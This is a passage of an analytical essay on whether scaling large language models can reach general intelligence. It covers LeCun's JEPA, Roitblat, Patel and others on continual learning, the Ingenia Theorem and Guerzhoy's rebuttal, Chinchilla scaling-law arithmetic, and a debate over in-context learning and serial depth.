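His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Suppose a robot sees a cup on a table and considers pushing it. One network, the encoder, turns the present image x into a list of numbers, s(x), that summarizes the scene. A second network, the predictor, takes s(x) and the push, a, and predicts the summary of the next image y. Training reduces the difference between the prediction and the real summary,

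‖P(s(x), a) − s(y)‖.

Because the system predicts a summary, it doesn't need to get every reflection on the cup right. But the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same summary, so the designers have to add something that prevents this. To plan, the robot tries out sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result comes closest to its goal. In 2025, Meta researchers trained a version called V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could guide a robot arm to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen before. The result is modest, but it weakens the claim in the November 2025 forum post that AI models can't learn from video in anything like the way LLMs learn from text.

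LeCun has also used a mathematical argument against systems that write one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 1% and n at 500, that is about 0.7%, so long answers would almost always go off course. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Reasoning models often backtrack after making a mistake in their chain of thought, and they write useful answers many thousands of tokens long. LeCun's argument about the physical world doesn't depend on this formula and is harder to dismiss.

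He often notes that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher without training for it, and that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. If a robot using a model trained mainly on text could do such chores in an unfamiliar house, that would be good evidence against his view. An LLM's proof of a hard theorem would not be good evidence against it, because he has never denied that LLMs can be good with symbols.

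### Roitblat: who structures the problem

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Roitblat (2025) distinguishes problems with a definite starting point, a fixed set of moves and a test for success, such as chess, from problems that have none of these. The second kind includes deciding what to do about flooding in Venice, where one must first settle whether the problem is the sea, the city or the carbon in the air. He argues that people turn problems of the second kind into problems of the first kind before a model starts work, and that the computer then does the easy part. He says people supply the training data, the network's design, the training task, the measure of progress and the prompt, among other things, while the machine only adjusts parameters. He calls this reliance on people "anthropogenic debt".

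One of Roitblat's examples is a study that compared the diagnoses of physicians, some of whom had access to an LLM, with those of the LLM on its own. The researchers had spent much time refining the prompt they gave the LLM. Roitblat therefore thinks the study compared a careful prompt with the physicians' hasty ones, and that much of the intelligence in the result came from the person who wrote the careful prompt.

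Roitblat pays particular attention to insight problems, where progress depends on seeing the problem in a new way. One example is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover a 64-square checkerboard that is missing two opposite corners, both red. They cannot, because every domino covers one red square and one black square, and the board has 30 red squares and 32 black ones. The same reasoning works for larger boards, while trial and error would have to start again for each one. Roitblat accepts that an LLM can give this answer, because people have published it. He does not think it could find such an idea for a problem that nobody has solved, and more text would only add insights that people have already had.

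It is harder to say what result would change his mind. A general system would have to choose its own problems and representations, solve problems of many types and check its own solutions. But he also argues that no benchmark can show that a system does this, because a correct answer can come from general intelligence, a narrow method or a memorized answer key. He says that inferring intelligence from success is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

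Roitblat is right as a point of logic, but scientists rarely have deductive proof and have to ask which explanation makes the results most likely. If a model solves problems that experts wrote last week and kept secret, memorization is a poor explanation. He calls for carefully designed experiments to test whether a competence is general, so he must think some results would be evidence that it is. His account of the machine's contribution is also a little unfair. It lists only gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and leaves out whatever the trained network can do. By the same reasoning, a student's teachers would deserve nearly all the credit for what the student can do.

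The debt seems to be a matter of degree. It falls as models do more of the work of dividing up a task, choosing tools and testing the result, and Roitblat doesn't show that it must stop falling. He accepts that general intelligence may be possible, but expects it to need inventions that nobody can yet predict.

### Patel: no improvement on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel reports spending many hours getting LLMs to help with his podcast by rewriting transcripts, choosing clips and writing essays with him. He rated them about five out of ten at these tasks, but was more bothered that they didn't improve, because an LLM loses his corrections when the session ends. A human assistant might start at the same level, but would learn what Patel likes, notice what went wrong and improve over six months.

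Patel asks the reader to imagine teaching the saxophone in the same way. A student tries once and fails. The teacher sends the student away, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to the next student, who has never played either. However good the notes become, no student will play well just from reading them. More training text would not solve this, because what an employee learns about a particular boss, team and set of files doesn't exist as text before the employee starts. Patel agrees that summaries of earlier sessions can work for software, where most of what matters is already in the files, but he finds them brittle elsewhere.

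Unlike Sutton or LeCun, he doesn't think developers must give up on LLMs. He expects AI that learns on the job to become hugely powerful without any further breakthrough, because copies could work in every occupation at once and pool what they learn, which people cannot do. In the 2025 essay he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. By December 2025, in *Thoughts on AI progress*, he expected developers to release early forms of continual learning soon but perhaps take another five to ten years to reach the human level. To change his mind, an LLM would have to work in the same office for six months and be much better at the job by the end, without engineers collecting data and retraining it for that job.

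Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, holds a roughly similar view. He told Patel in October 2025 that useful AI colleagues were about a decade away. He said current models were deficient in several areas, including continual learning, handling images and other media, and using a computer, and he expected the field to work through these problems one by one. He harshly criticized reinforcement learning because it rewards or penalizes every step of a long attempt according to whether the final answer was right, so it can reward wrong steps that happened not to affect the answer. He also suspects that LLMs remember too much, and would like a smaller "cognitive core" that keeps the methods of thought and looks up facts.

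In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that developers should scale current systems as far as possible, because these will be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. He guessed that one or two further breakthroughs would be necessary. In January 2026 he mentioned continual learning, learning from a few examples, long-term memory and better planning as candidates. Hassabis also invests in models that simulate the physical world, so he agrees with part of LeCun's diagnosis, but he doesn't share LeCun's view that LLMs are the wrong starting point.

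Ilya Sutskever's position is the hardest to classify. He helped to start the era of scaling at OpenAI and now runs a company called Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that this era was ending and that the field needed new ideas again. His main concern was that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises programming contests for 10,000 hours and wins, while another practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has the better career. Reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble tests produces more models like the first student. Sutskever expects a superintelligence to start as a very quick learner, like an eager 15-year-old who hasn't yet learned a trade, and to pick up skills as it is used. This is close to Patel's idea of AI that learns at work, but Sutskever thinks models lack a better principle of generalization.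 He declined to describe that principle, so it is unclear whether he would still call the result an LLM.

### A claimed proof that learning cannot work

All of these people think that some machine could become generally intelligent. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, agree that this is possible in theory but argue that nobody can achieve it by training a system on data. They call their result the Ingenia Theorem, after an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia.

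Ingenia has far better conditions than any real developer. She can draw perfect samples from a distribution D of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation s with a behaviour b. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented, and some program that behaves like a human is certain to exist. Situations are strings of n bits, and for each one a set B_s of the possible behaviours B counts as human-like. Within a size limit K, Ingenia must find a program A for which

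Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The first term on the right is the chance that a random behaviour would be acceptable. The second, ε(n), is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. So A only has to do slightly better than chance, and Ingenia only has to find such an A with a probability that meets the same weak condition as ε(n). Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this is intractable, meaning that the required time and data grow so fast with n that the task is hopeless for situations as complex as real ones.

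The proof turns another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, into this one. In that problem, we are given samples of x and y and promised that either a small, efficient program predicts y from x every time, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these cases apart is intractable, on standard assumptions in complexity theory. Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. We could feed it the samples, test the program it produces on fresh ones, and repeat this several times. If the best program beat chance, we would be in the first case, and otherwise in the second. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Ingenia's method cannot exist.

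In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) accepts the logic of the reduction but says that it concerns the wrong problem. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any distribution that a computer can generate efficiently, so the contradiction follows only if Ingenia's method works on all such distributions. But she only wanted a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. A person playing chess makes legal moves, for example, and a person writing English mostly produces grammatical sentences. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no efficient method can learn every learnable pattern, which theorists had known in one form or another since the 1980s.

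Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify more than a decade ago. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, and even that a computer cannot learn to separate dark images from bright ones. The mistake is like calling one logic puzzle hard because it belongs to a class that contains hard puzzles. Networks learned ImageNet because their design suited natural images, so a proof about AGI would have to show that no design could suit human behaviour in the same way.

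Guerzhoy considers whether one might repair the proof by arguing that part of human behaviour may be unlearnable, since people can follow algorithms whose output is very hard to predict, such as text encrypted with a secret key. But people write down their steps when they carry out long algorithms, and learning may become much easier if the data include those steps. If the data leave out the key, the task is impossible for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. Guerzhoy argues that this kind of proof faces serious obstacles, but does not claim that AGI is achievable.

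I think his reply is decisive against the theorem as a claim about AGI, and a rough calculation supports it. Suppose an answer is 1,000 bits long and 2^900 of the 2^1000 possible strings would be acceptable. A random string is then acceptable with probability 2^−100, so a chatbot that gives a sensible answer one time in ten beats chance by an enormous factor. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail even the theorem's low standard, which is very hard to believe for answers of this length. They can reply that the theorem is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex. That is true, but this growth depends on the structure of human behaviour, about which the theorem assumes nothing.

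Van Rooij and Guest still hold that AI systems are only decoys of human cognition, and in a 2026 paper they warned psychologists about the risks of combining psychology with AI. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue separately that artificial general intelligence is impossible, because people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture well enough to reproduce intelligence. Their argument does not rely on the Ingenia Theorem, so Guerzhoy's objection does not apply to it. But it also assumes that an intelligent machine must be built from an accurate model of such systems, although people manage in an unpredictable world without one.

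### What AI researchers told the AAAI

Sceptics often cite an AAAI survey to show that most of the field agrees with them. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. AAAI ran the survey for a study that 24 experienced researchers carried out between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, and 53% were from North America. 67% were affiliated mainly with academia and 19% with corporate research.

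The 76% may be a percentage of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. If the share who answered the AGI questions was between these, the 76% would be a percentage of roughly 150 to 260 people, who had chosen to give their opinion on the subject. They also answered before most of the reasoning models now in use existed.

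The wording matters more, because the question was about scaling up all current approaches, while The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the result as a verdict on language models. Patel could answer "very unlikely" and still expect an LLM with continual learning to become AGI in the 2030s. LeCun could give the same answer because he thinks LLMs are a dead end. The questions on reasoning are slightly more informative about remedies. When AAAI asked what share of symbolic techniques (explicit rules and logic rather than learned weights) human-level reasoning would need, 61.8% of those who answered said half or more. That is closer to Chollet's combination of program search and neural networks than to anything Patel or Sutton has proposed.

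## The case that scaling will be enough

Most optimists about LLMs start from the fact that, for years, developers got better models by training larger networks on more text. The models often improved at tasks that sceptics had said would need a new design. The best-known early statement of the optimists' view is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen wrote after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and otherwise much the same, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. Gwern concluded that, once researchers have a network design that scales, they can "simply train ever larger NNs and ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". He contrasted this "strong" hypothesis with a weaker one, which he attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must still find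 the right algorithms piece by piece before scaling them. Hassabis's guess that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs is closer to the weaker version.

Gwern saw predicting text as only part of AGI, calling GPT "Not the whole picture, but a big part". He asked whether developers would soon build much larger models that also handled video and learned by reinforcement on thousands of tasks. The answer, in a note added to the essay in October 2025, is "Roughly, yes."

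According to the forum post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that further scaling would bring current systems to human level, and found it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. The post also cites Sholto Douglas of Google DeepMind and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who argue that many failures on long tasks happen only because models aren't reliable enough at each step. A model that fails at 5% of steps completes a 15-step task only 46% of the time, but one that fails at 1% of steps completes it 86% of the time. LeCun used the same formula to argue that long answers must go wrong, but he held the error rate fixed, whereas Douglas and Bricken expect scaling to lower it.

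### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss to the size of the run. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the sentence about floor tiles, a model that gives "408" a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11. The reported loss is an average over a lot of text.

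In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grow. In line with their results, Hoffmann and colleagues also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

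Their published numbers contained an error, so this example uses the corrected ones from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024): E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the second term is 482.01/(7 × 10^10)^0.3478, or 0.0815, and the third is 2085.43/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658, or 0.0752. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.974. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so we can compare this run with two others.

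| Weights | Tokens | Operations | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.0503 | 0.1248 | 1.992 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.886 |

The run in the middle row uses the same amount of computing as the first, but trains a model four times as large on a quarter of the text, and does worse. Hoffmann and colleagues' main practical finding was that model size and data should grow together, at about 20 tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio only gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. The larger Olmo 3 model was pretrained on about 170 tokens per weight.

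The bottom row uses a hundred times as much computing as the top one. The predicted loss falls by 0.088, so the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%. The formula's limit, with unlimited model size and data, is 16.2%.

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the 2022 paper by reading the position and colour of each dot, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The paper had rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The original team confirmed that the fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Even without the rounding, the original numbers give the largest run in the table a loss of 1.806, which is below the corrected formula's minimum for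 any model. The corrected fit agrees with Chinchilla's 20 tokens per weight, whereas the original implied about 70. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later extracted data from the same figure and confirmed that model size and data should grow together and that the original margin of error was more than forty times too narrow.

Optimists can point to GPT-4, whose performance OpenAI reported predicting from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula gets less accurate the further it is extended beyond the runs used to fit it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for alternative fits that match the data at least as well as the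 standard procedure's fit. When these fits are extended to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss differ by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this comes from poor fitting, but on an artificial data set, even the estimates from fits within 1% of the best possible one differed by a factor of 75. The computing needed for a given improvement is therefore very uncertain. The formula also assumes that more computing always helps, since it has no term that could make the loss rise or stop falling early.

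Training data may run out before money does. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) is a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The sceptic estimates that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 operations. At 20 tokens per weight, that means about 6 × 10^17 tokens, or 100,000 times as many as Olmo was pretrained on. The believer expects models to generate much of their own training data, and quotes Amodei, who told Patel of the data shortage, "My guess is that this will not be a blocker." Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040. Two years later, he argued that LLMs also need a way to learn on the job.

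### From loss to abilities

We can't tell from a forecast of a model's loss what the model will be able to do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 1% to 99%. Its loss on those tokens falls by 4.6, but its average loss falls by less than 0.0005. The improvement in the table could reflect about 190 new abilities of this size, or none if the model only gets a little better at guessing names and common phrases. According to *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical forum post, performance on most of GPT-3's tests rose smoothly with size, while addition, subtraction and symbol substitution improved suddenly.

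Gwern argues that the abilities should come anyway. A model that predicts English one character at a time needs 8 bits per character if it guesses at random. Learning how common each letter is gets it to about 5, learning words gets it to 3 or 4, and by about 2 its sentences have begun to make sense. People need about 0.7. By then, the gap between a good model and a person consists of rare mistakes, such as writing that ice cream put in a freezer will melt, or forgetting that a character has died. Each mistake adds almost nothing to the average number of bits, but to avoid all of them a model would need common sense, logic and a grasp of what other people are thinking. He concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction."

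The conclusion is plausible for a model that predicts text perfectly, but no model will. Gwern admits that the argument never convinced him before GPT-3. A model might need more text than exists, or use up its capacity on surface details. Patel's sceptic also says that models already predict text better than people do. If that is right, they have surpassed people at prediction without becoming generally intelligent, though the two claims may rest on different measures of how well people predict text.

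Gwern's own figures show that the link between loss and abilities is loose. He thought GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, and wondered what another 30% reduction would bring. He seems to have compared GPT-2's loss in bits with GPT-3's in natural units. In natural units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so it fell by only a quarter, and the large change in abilities came with a smaller change in loss than he thought. He wrote "I don't know" in reply to an imaginary questioner who asked what larger models would learn.

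### Prediction as practice in learning

Scaling laws don't weaken the fixed-set argument, because a model with a very low loss still has frozen weights. Optimists therefore need separate replies to the argument. They have five, which don't all deny the same premise.

One argument is that a model can acquire the process of learning by imitating finished text. Gwern starts with arithmetic. A network needs less capacity to memorize a few thousand sums than to represent addition, so it memorizes first. But there are a million ways to add two numbers below 1,000, and at some point representing addition takes less capacity than memorizing the sums. Gwern thinks the same happens with learning itself. The internet is full of documents that have their own rules, such as a table with an unusual layout or the instructions for a new game, and no network can memorize rules it hasn't seen. The best way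 to predict the rest of such a document is to work out the rules from its beginning. Training on enough of these documents therefore rewards a general ability to learn from context.

Some evidence from outside language fits this account. In one set of video games, agents trained on hundreds of levels did worse on new levels than on the ones they had practised, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with them. OpenAI trained a network to control a robot hand in millions of varied simulations, and the network learned to test how the hand behaved each time and adjust without changing its weights. "You can't stop it," the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick said of this kind of learning in systems with memory that practise on a series of related tasks.

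*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* doubts that networks often find the underlying method, mainly because many different functions fit the same data equally well but give different results elsewhere, as the scaling-law fits do. A network trained on points from the curve y = x² can match them closely by joining them up, without discovering the equation. The post cites an experiment in which researchers built small networks that could in principle represent the rules of the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, and trained them on over a million examples. The smallest networks failed to learn even two steps of the game, though larger ones did better. Gwern could reply that he would expect this, since he thinks small networks get stuck on shortcuts. But that doesn't show how large a network must be to find a method as complicated as learning a new science.

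This kind of training also rewards learning only within the text a model processes at once. For Olmo, that was at most the length of a long document, so training did not reward learning over months. Even if Gwern is right, prediction may produce a model that learns quickly but soon stops learning.

### Longer tasks

Reinforcement learning on long tasks might train a model to learn as it works. A model can usually do a five-minute training task with what it already knows. But if the task is to maintain an unfamiliar program for a month, a model that takes useful notes and stops repeating its mistakes will succeed more often, and training will reinforce whatever in its weights produced that behavior. On this view, even if imitation doesn't give a model the process of learning, other kinds of training can. Critics would have to show that they can't for their argument to cover models trained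 by more than imitation.

Patel's believer describes how developers could train a model on progressively harder tasks. The model first practises making 500-line changes to a program, and initially succeeds once in 100 attempts. Once training has raised its success rate to 90%, developers can move on to 1,000-line changes. The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds at each new stage, so each task can't be too much harder than the last.

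Longer tasks also give less feedback. A budget that covers 100,000 one-hour attempts covers only about 600 attempts at a task that takes a 160-hour working month, and each attempt may end in a single verdict of success or failure. In the discussion of Byrnes's March 2026 post, the reader who defended scaling most strongly agreed that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to build this skill and that current models are bad at it. He still found it plausible that continued scaling would produce real continual learning, but added that developers might need purpose-built methods first.

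### Knowing enough already

People need to learn on the job partly because nobody can learn every trade in advance, but an LLM comes much closer to doing so. If its training covers most kinds of problem that people face, then a task that is new to an employee may be one the model was trained on, or a mixture of such tasks. On this view, the premise that open-ended work needs a growing set of solvable problems is false, or at least false for most paid work.

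Byrnes accepts much of this. When a reader pointed out that models could do programming tasks that take a person eight hours, he answered that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do them without learning anything new. Reading that much would take a person about a hundred years, day and night. Similarly, he said, anyone can picture a pink fuzzy microphone falling out of a helicopter into a stadium full of rabbits without learning anything new. Still, the reply works better for general skills than for facts about a particular workplace, like those behind Patel's complaint about his podcast.

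Critics reply that combining known ideas, however many, differs from forming new ones. Ord (2024) expresses this distinction mathematically in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*. Suppose we know the value of a function at some points and want to estimate it at a new one.

- In interpolation, the new point lies among the old ones. More exactly, it is a weighted average of them, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.
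- In extrapolation, it lies beyond them but in a direction that they already mark out. The weights still add up to 1, but some are negative or greater than 1.
- In hyperpolation, no such weights exist, because the new point lies in a direction along which the old points don't vary at all.

If all the known points lie on a line drawn across a sheet of paper, estimating a value between two of them is interpolation, estimating one further along the line is extrapolation, and estimating one anywhere else on the sheet is hyperpolation. The data contain no variation away from the line, but their pattern can still suggest what lies there. For example, suppose scientists measure heights along a line and find that they fit cos(√(x² + 400)). The 400 looks arbitrary, but it equals 20², so the line could be a slice through a circular ripple, 20 units from its centre. Replacing the 20 with a variable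 y gives cos(√(x² + y²)), which is cos(r), where r is the distance from the centre. The ripple therefore has a simpler equation than the slice. Infinitely many other surfaces would also fit the data, so the ripple is a best guess rather than a deduction.

Ord thinks that much of the most creative science works like this, and gives non-Euclidean geometry and quantum mechanics as examples. He suggested that AI models are bad at it. As a sign of this, he noted that no general-purpose model seemed to have produced a new result in mathematics or science. Models have since produced such results, but TsviBT's distinction implies that they may have done so by combining old concepts.

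The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to turn into a test. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), which LeCun co-wrote, shows that data with many features almost never allow interpolation in the strict sense. If the features vary independently, a new example falls within the range of n earlier ones on any one feature with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), and it must do so on every feature to count as interpolation. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, the chance is at most about two in a billion. So critics who say that networks "only interpolate" cannot mean it in that strict sense.

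Ord's term, hyperpolation, has a similar problem. A thousand examples span at most 999 dimensions, so if each has 10,000 features, nearly every new example would count as hyperpolation, including an ordinary photograph of a cat. With many more examples than features, the examples would usually span the whole space and nothing would count. Ord allows for this by suggesting that we ask whether a new point leaves the curved surface on which natural data tend to lie. But nobody knows what that surface looks like for ideas, so people who disagree about whether a proof was a new idea will probably still disagree after reading his definitions.

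One of Ord's examples supports the optimists. Some systems can generate a plausible video of what happens next from a single photograph. This is hyperpolation, because the photograph contains no variation over time. The systems do it well because they were trained on videos, each of which showed how a still image continues. Ord says that these networks learn *to generalize*, while most networks learn a generalization. An LLM's training data describes many occasions on which people replaced an old concept with a better one, so the LLM might learn how to make such steps in the same way. But developers can collect millions of videos, while there have been far fewer scientific revolutions, and most accounts of them were written by people who already knew the answer.

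### The line of models as the learner

Another reply is that a single frozen model can solve only a limited set of problems, but LLMs are not limited in this way if the term covers a developer's whole line of models. Each new model learns from text and tasks that were not used to train the last one, so the set grows with every release. In the toy field of 30 concepts, the system that developers retrained every four weeks finished ahead of the steady learner.

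One reader of Byrnes's post suggested a way to make a line of models learn more like a person. A model with a context window of 10 million tokens could hold roughly a year of one person's speech, so it could spend several months learning about a job in context. Developers would then train the next model on whatever had worked. Another reader proposed looking at ChatGPT as a cognitive scientist might without knowing how it was built. Over the years, the scientist would see ChatGPT try things, get complaints and stop doing them.

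Patel's sceptic would object here that Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and that he did not become more intelligent by knowing it. By this argument, as by Chollet's distinction between a training procedure and the program it produces, the credit for an improving line of models belongs to the developers' whole operation, including the engineers. This may not matter for predicting what AI will be able to do next year. It does matter for whether the line could continue without people, because somebody has to supply each new model with material that goes beyond what the last one knew. That material now comes partly from human writers and partly from models' own attempts at tasks that a program can check.

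### AI that finds what is missing

The remaining reply is that even if a frozen LLM can't learn as people do, and no amount of retraining will fix that, it could still be good enough at AI research to help find a system that does learn that way. Anyone who makes this reply is again denying that open-ended work needs a growing set of solvable problems, but only for AI research, where known ideas may be enough, as one of Byrnes's readers argued.

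A commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* describes how scaling could lead to AGI indirectly. Developers scale LLMs until the models can automate the search for better algorithms. The search leads to a design much better than the transformer, a model built on that design searches again more competently, and one of its successors is AGI. The commenter thinks scaling transformers alone might also produce AGI, but so inefficiently that the search would produce it first. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes a similar sequence, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so help to find better ways of training their successors.

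Byrnes could accept nearly all of this without giving up his argument, since he expects that somebody will eventually write a program that learns continually in his sense. He and the people who make this reply agree that such a program would not be a frozen LLM, but they disagree about how much LLMs can help to find it. Another commenter on the same post doubts that LLMs can help much, because in his experience with the models of 2024, they were excellent at retrieving ideas and terrible at suggesting them.

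The reply would be circular if finding the missing algorithm required a new concept of the kind that LLMs supposedly can't form, but a search can sometimes find new things without forming the concept first. Ord points out that evolution produced eyes and wings, which were far from anything that existed three billion years ago. Mutation changes one letter of DNA as easily as another, and the environment then tests the resulting animal. A program can likewise change computer code freely and run it to see whether the change helped. An LLM could do much better than random mutation by choosing which changes to try. But as Byrnes noted, each candidate learning algorithm must run for a long time before anyone can judge it. If short experiments turn out to predict the results of long ones, as scaling laws do for loss, the search will take far less compute, and LLMs could make progress on it without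 first having the ability they are looking for.

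## Can a model with frozen weights run a learning process in its context?

Nobody would need to search for a better learning algorithm if LLMs could already learn whole new fields within their context windows. Byrnes predicted that they can't, even with the textbook in context. He gave a detailed reason in the comments under his March 2026 post. The reader who thought that continued scaling might produce real continual learning, whom another participant calls Alex, disputed that reason over several rounds.

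### Linear algebra for a model that has never seen it

Byrnes imagines an LLM trained only on text from before linear algebra existed, or on modern text with the subject and everything that builds on it removed. Someone puts several linear algebra textbooks into its context window and asks tricky questions that the books don't directly answer. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail and that it wouldn't be able to develop the subject further.

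His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another, and an eigenvector is a list that a matrix turns into a multiple of itself. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), so (1, 1) is one of its eigenvectors. Someone who doesn't know how a matrix acts on a list can't understand this, and most sentences in a textbook connect several ideas like these. A person with the books and a notepad would learn the material in weeks or months, but Byrnes attributes her progress to changes in her brain and thinks the notepad is optional. If she could send her notes back to her earlier self, she would still need weeks of study then, because she would have to learn from the notes as she would from another textbook.

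Alex had suggested that a model could leave itself notes. Byrnes answered that the model reads its notes and the textbooks "with fresh eyes" every time it produces a token. Because its weights haven't changed, it still can't make sense of anything it didn't understand on the previous forward pass, including whatever it has just written.

Byrnes also offers indirect evidence. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, some people doing very original work report that LLMs fall back on familiar concepts, and models tend to fail on large private programs unlike anything online. These observations fit his view, but they fit equally well with the milder view that models do learn from context, but slowly and unreliably.

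### Stored activations in place of changed weights

Alex next argued that a model doesn't begin each pass with nothing. For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the layer processes a later token, it computes a third list, a query, and compares it with the earlier keys. It then adds up the earlier values, counting those with the best-matching keys most heavily. This is called attention. The software stores the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid computing them again.

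Alex argued that new cache entries don't differ much in principle from new weights, since both change what the network does with the same input on the next forward pass. A model could work out the idea of a matrix, write an explanation of it, and draw on the cache entries for that explanation whenever the idea came up. Alex wasn't sure that pretraining would ever teach a model to do this.

The cache can hold about as many numbers as the model has weights. Llama 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, stores 65,536 numbers for each token, so its cache holds about 8.4 billion numbers at 128,000 tokens of context. But a cache this large greatly slows output. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) estimates that one processor serving this model to many users can produce about 10,000 tokens a second if each user has 1,024 tokens of context, but only about 130 if each has 128,000.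 To reduce this problem, Hazy Research uses gradient descent to train a much smaller cache for a set of documents, without changing the weights. This supports Alex's comparison, because the trained cache does a job that changed weights could also do. But a separate program does the training, so the model isn't learning the subject by reading.

Byrnes objected that information in the cache can't move from a later layer to an earlier one. He did not dispute the cache's size.

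### Serial depth

We can picture the computation as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell uses results from the row below, in its own column and the columns to its left. A result in row 7 of column 12 can therefore affect row 8 of column 72, but not row 4 of that column. Each step along a path through the grid goes up one row, so no path has more steps than there are layers.

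This limits serial depth, the number of steps that must run in order because each needs the previous result. GPT-3 has 96 layers. If a network of that depth processed a textbook of 200,000 tokens, it would perform 19.2 million layer computations, but the longest chain in which each computation depends on the one before would be only 96. Byrnes thinks this is a serious obstacle to understanding linear algebra. The cells in one row can process many sentences at once, but he doesn't expect any of them to make progress on eigenvectors until a lower row has worked out matrix multiplication.

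The phrase "with fresh eyes" is slightly misleading here, because a new pass can use everything in the cache and so benefits from far more computation than it performs itself. But a result computed in one row is available only to the rows above it. If a representation of what a matrix is first forms in row 60, only the 36 rows from 61 to 96 can do anything that depends on it.

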